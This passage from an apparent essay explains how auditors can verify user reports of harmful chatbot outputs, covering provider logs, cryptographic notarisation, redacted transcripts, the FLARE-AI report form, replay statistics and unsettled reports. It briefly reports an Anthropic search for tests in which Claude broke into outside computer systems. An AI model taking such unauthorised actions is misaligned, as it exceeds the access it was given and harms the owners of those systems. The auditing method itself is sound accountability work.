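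A browser extension can automatically save a session's text, page address and time, much as RegretsReporter did for videos. This prevents copying errors and makes casual forgery less likely, but a determined user can still tamper with the extension. A recording that began weeks before the complaint would be more convincing, since a forger would have had to plan ahead, but volunteers would have to give up far more privacy.

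The provider's logs are usually the best record of what the model wrote. The right conversation is easy to find if the report includes a session identifier, the code the provider uses for that conversation. Longpre and colleagues included an optional field for this code, and several developers asked them for something more convenient than typing it in, such as an automatically generated link.

Without an identifier, the company has to search its transcripts and may miss relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered a set of relevant transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected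 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

Looking up one known conversation is much easier than searching for a type of event, and these records were largely from tests and training. Still, if a company says it searched its logs and found nothing, an auditor should ask which logs it searched and how.

Outsiders often can't do the search themselves. In one research programme, Anthropic kept all the raw data on its own servers and gave its outside partners only aggregated results. This protects users, but it means nobody outside the company can match a complaint to a conversation. A company could solve this by letting a user who files a report authorise the release of a single conversation. The auditor would then get the company's own copy without seeing anyone else's chats.

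Organisations that buy AI systems may have a third copy of a session. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected doctors' reports about an AI scribe, a product that writes up medical appointments. The reports included the scribe's text and a history of the doctor's edits. Records like these let a hospital see what the scribe wrote without relying on the doctor's memory or asking the company that made the scribe.

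### Proving what a server sent

Cryptography can be used to check an exchange without the company's help. When a browser connects securely to a website, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on secret keys. Each message then carries a code computed with those keys, which lets the recipient check that nobody altered it on the way.

This convinces only the user, because the browser has the same keys as the server. A dishonest user could write a fake answer and compute a valid code for it. A recording of the connection therefore doesn't prove what the server sent.

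Protocols such as TLSNotary split the browser's keys between the user and a second computer, called the notary. The user can't forge an answer without the notary's share, and the notary can't read the conversation. The notary signs a record of the session, and the user can later reveal parts of it while hiding the rest. Whoever runs the notary could help the user cheat, so it is safest for the auditor to run it.

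The reporter has to involve the notary while the server is sending the page. They can often do this later by reopening a saved conversation, which makes the server send it again, but not if they have deleted the conversation. The extra steps would also put off most ordinary users unless someone built them into an easy reporting tool.

AI companies could make all this much simpler by signing every conversation. A digital signature is a code that only the company can produce but anyone can check. A user who kept a signed copy could prove years later what the model wrote, even if the company had deleted its logs. The signature would have to cover the user's messages as well, or someone could pair a genuine answer with a question they never asked.

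### Is anything missing?

An authentic excerpt from a chat can still be misleading. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of dangerous myths about insulin and submits only the third myth. A valid cryptographic proof could show that the model wrote that passage, but the auditor would need the earlier messages to see that the chatbot was warning against the myth.

The auditor also needs any files the user uploaded, their custom instructions (standing requests that apply to every conversation) and any memories the chatbot had stored about them. A shared link may include none of these. The user could show their settings on a video call, but the settings may have changed since the conversation. For example, if the chatbot has since saved a new memory, the auditor will see information the model did not have at the time. Often only the company can reconstruct the model's full input, which includes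 the company's own hidden instructions.

People can have good reasons for removing parts of a record. The Character.AI users who donated their chats to researchers could remove sensitive passages first, and Mozilla's volunteers could delete pages from their trails. An auditor could allow cuts but require each one to be marked with the number of messages removed. For a random sample of reports, a reviewer bound to confidentiality could ask to read the removed messages. If they often changed the meaning of the exchange, the auditor would have reason to trust the other cut transcripts less.

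### What report forms leave out

Reporters also need to identify the exact system they used. Claude comes in several model families and versions, and has different modes, such as one for extended thinking. People may use it through Anthropic's website, through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) or inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a problem efficiently, as well as the user's location, because it determines which laws apply.

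Longpre and colleagues found that most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box, which makes reports hard to sort. When three bugs affected different Claude models in 2025, a complaint that mentioned only "Claude" would have been little help in telling them apart.

The forms also differ in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Reporters generally wanted short forms, but the organisations that receive reports wanted detailed ones.

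The proposed FLARE-AI form is meant to satisfy both. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Reporters have to complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the problem. They can also attach files and describe their contents. Reporters who don't know which model they used can select "unknown".

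The software puts the report into a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can download the report or send it to several developers and databases at once. Each report has a unique identifier, so an auditor who combines those databases can remove duplicates if the recipients keep the identifier.

This would be a clear improvement for experienced testers, but it is less certain that it would help ordinary users. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

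The fields that matter most for verification, such as the session identifier and the steps to reproduce the problem, are optional. Someone in a hurry might submit little more than a description and the name of a model. Making those fields compulsory would probably deter many reports. A report button inside the chatbot could avoid this choice by automatically filling in the model version, the time and the session identifier.

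### Does the fault recur?

An auditor can replay a reported conversation by sending the same messages to the chatbot again, but because the answers vary, one harmless reply means very little. If a fault occurs once in 200 tries on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replays is

1 − (199/200)^100 ≈ 39%

If a fault appears in an average of 1 in 200 replays of a conversation, more than half of the auditors who replay it 100 times will not see the fault. An auditor would need 598 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

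Software can easily send one question 598 times, but someone still has to judge the replies. If an automatic checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag about six of the 598 even if the fault never appears, so people should review the replies it flags.

Long conversations are harder to replay. If the auditor sends the user's messages one at a time, the model's first reply will probably differ from the original, and the user's later messages may no longer fit the conversation. The auditor can instead load the recorded conversation, including the model's earlier replies, and regenerate only the last reply. This generally requires the API, where the model may have different instructions and safeguards than on the website.

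We can calculate how much a failure to reproduce the fault should count against a report. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the report is equally likely to be genuine or invented. Suppose also that a genuine fault would appear in one replay in 200, while an invented one would never appear. If the report is genuine, there is a 61% chance that 100 replays would all fail to show the fault. If it is invented, they would always fail to show it. After 100 replays without the fault, the chance that the report is genuine therefore falls from 50% to 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or about 38%.

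The failure counts for even less if the company may have changed the model since the exchange:

| Replays, all harmless | Chance the report is genuine if the model is unchanged | Chance the report is genuine if an update had a 50% chance of removing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 38% | 45% |
| 598 | 5% | 34% |

If the model hasn't changed since the session, 598 clean replays are strong evidence against the report. If the model has been updated, there is still about a one in three chance that the report is genuine. Users often can't tell which version they used. Longpre and colleagues note that problems with online services may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed them, so a company that fixes a fault quickly may prevent outsiders from confirming it. The company could avoid this by keeping old versions available to auditors for a few months.

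If a fault depends on the user's stored memories, an auditor might never reproduce it from a new account, even after replaying the session thousands of times on an unchanged model. The user could replay the session on their own account while the auditor watches, but each attempt might add to those memories and change the next answer.

A replay that reproduces the reported fault is more useful than one that doesn't. If three of 600 replays reproduce it, the fault exists, even if the original screenshot was forged. The estimated rate for that conversation alone is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.5%. The auditor should publish the number of attempts along with the failures.

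### Was it harmful by a stated standard?

The auditor should choose the standard before reading the reports, and two reviewers should apply it separately. Agreement among a larger group, such as the reviewers Deng and colleagues recruited, may show only that a complaint is understandable.

If reviewers judge an exchange against the company's own policy, they need the version that applied on the day of the exchange. The FLARE-AI software helps with this by finding policies relevant to the system the reporter selects. But a company can permit outputs that hurt people, so an auditor who used only its policies would miss some harm.

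A pharmacist can judge from a transcript that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but an auditor would need medical records or a witness to establish that the user took it and became ill. Many audits don't need that evidence, because the advice would be a fault even if the user had ignored it. Asking for medical records would also discourage people from reporting.

Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that flattery or subtle misinformation might seem minor to one person but be serious when it affects many. The form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Reporters can say a good deal about individual severity, but they see only their own conversations, so their rating for society will usually be a guess. An auditor with usage data could estimate societal severity better.

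In some cases, collecting the evidence may be a crime, because possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even when an AI system generated it. The FLARE-AI form therefore blocks reports involving such material and directs people to specialised authorities. An ordinary auditor can't safely verify these cases and has to rely on the authorities' findings.

### Reports that nobody can settle

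Checking every report may take too many resources. Dai and colleagues mention verifying a subset. If the auditor chooses that subset at random, they can use it to estimate how many of the other reports are true, but this is difficult because many checks will have no clear result.

Suppose an auditor receives 1,000 reports and investigates 100 chosen at random. Using logs or full transcripts, the auditor confirms 40 and finds that 15 are false. The other 45 remain unsettled, for example because the user deleted the conversation or the company would not search its records. The share of true reports in the sample could be from 40%, if all the unsettled ones are false, to 85%, if they are all true. For the full 1,000, that means roughly 400 to 850 true reports, and sampling error makes the range somewhat wider.

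It is better to publish the numbers of confirmed, false and unsettled reports separately, with the reasons the last group could not be settled. Ignoring the unsettled reports would give a neater answer of 40 / 55, or 73%, but it assumes that they are true as often as the settled ones. They may be true more often or less often. Forgers have good reason to claim that they deleted the conversation, but so do people who were ashamed of what they told a chatbot. Harms that develop over weeks of private conversation are also among the hardest to document. An auditor who counted only confirmed reports would mostly find short, impersonal exchanges that were easy to check.
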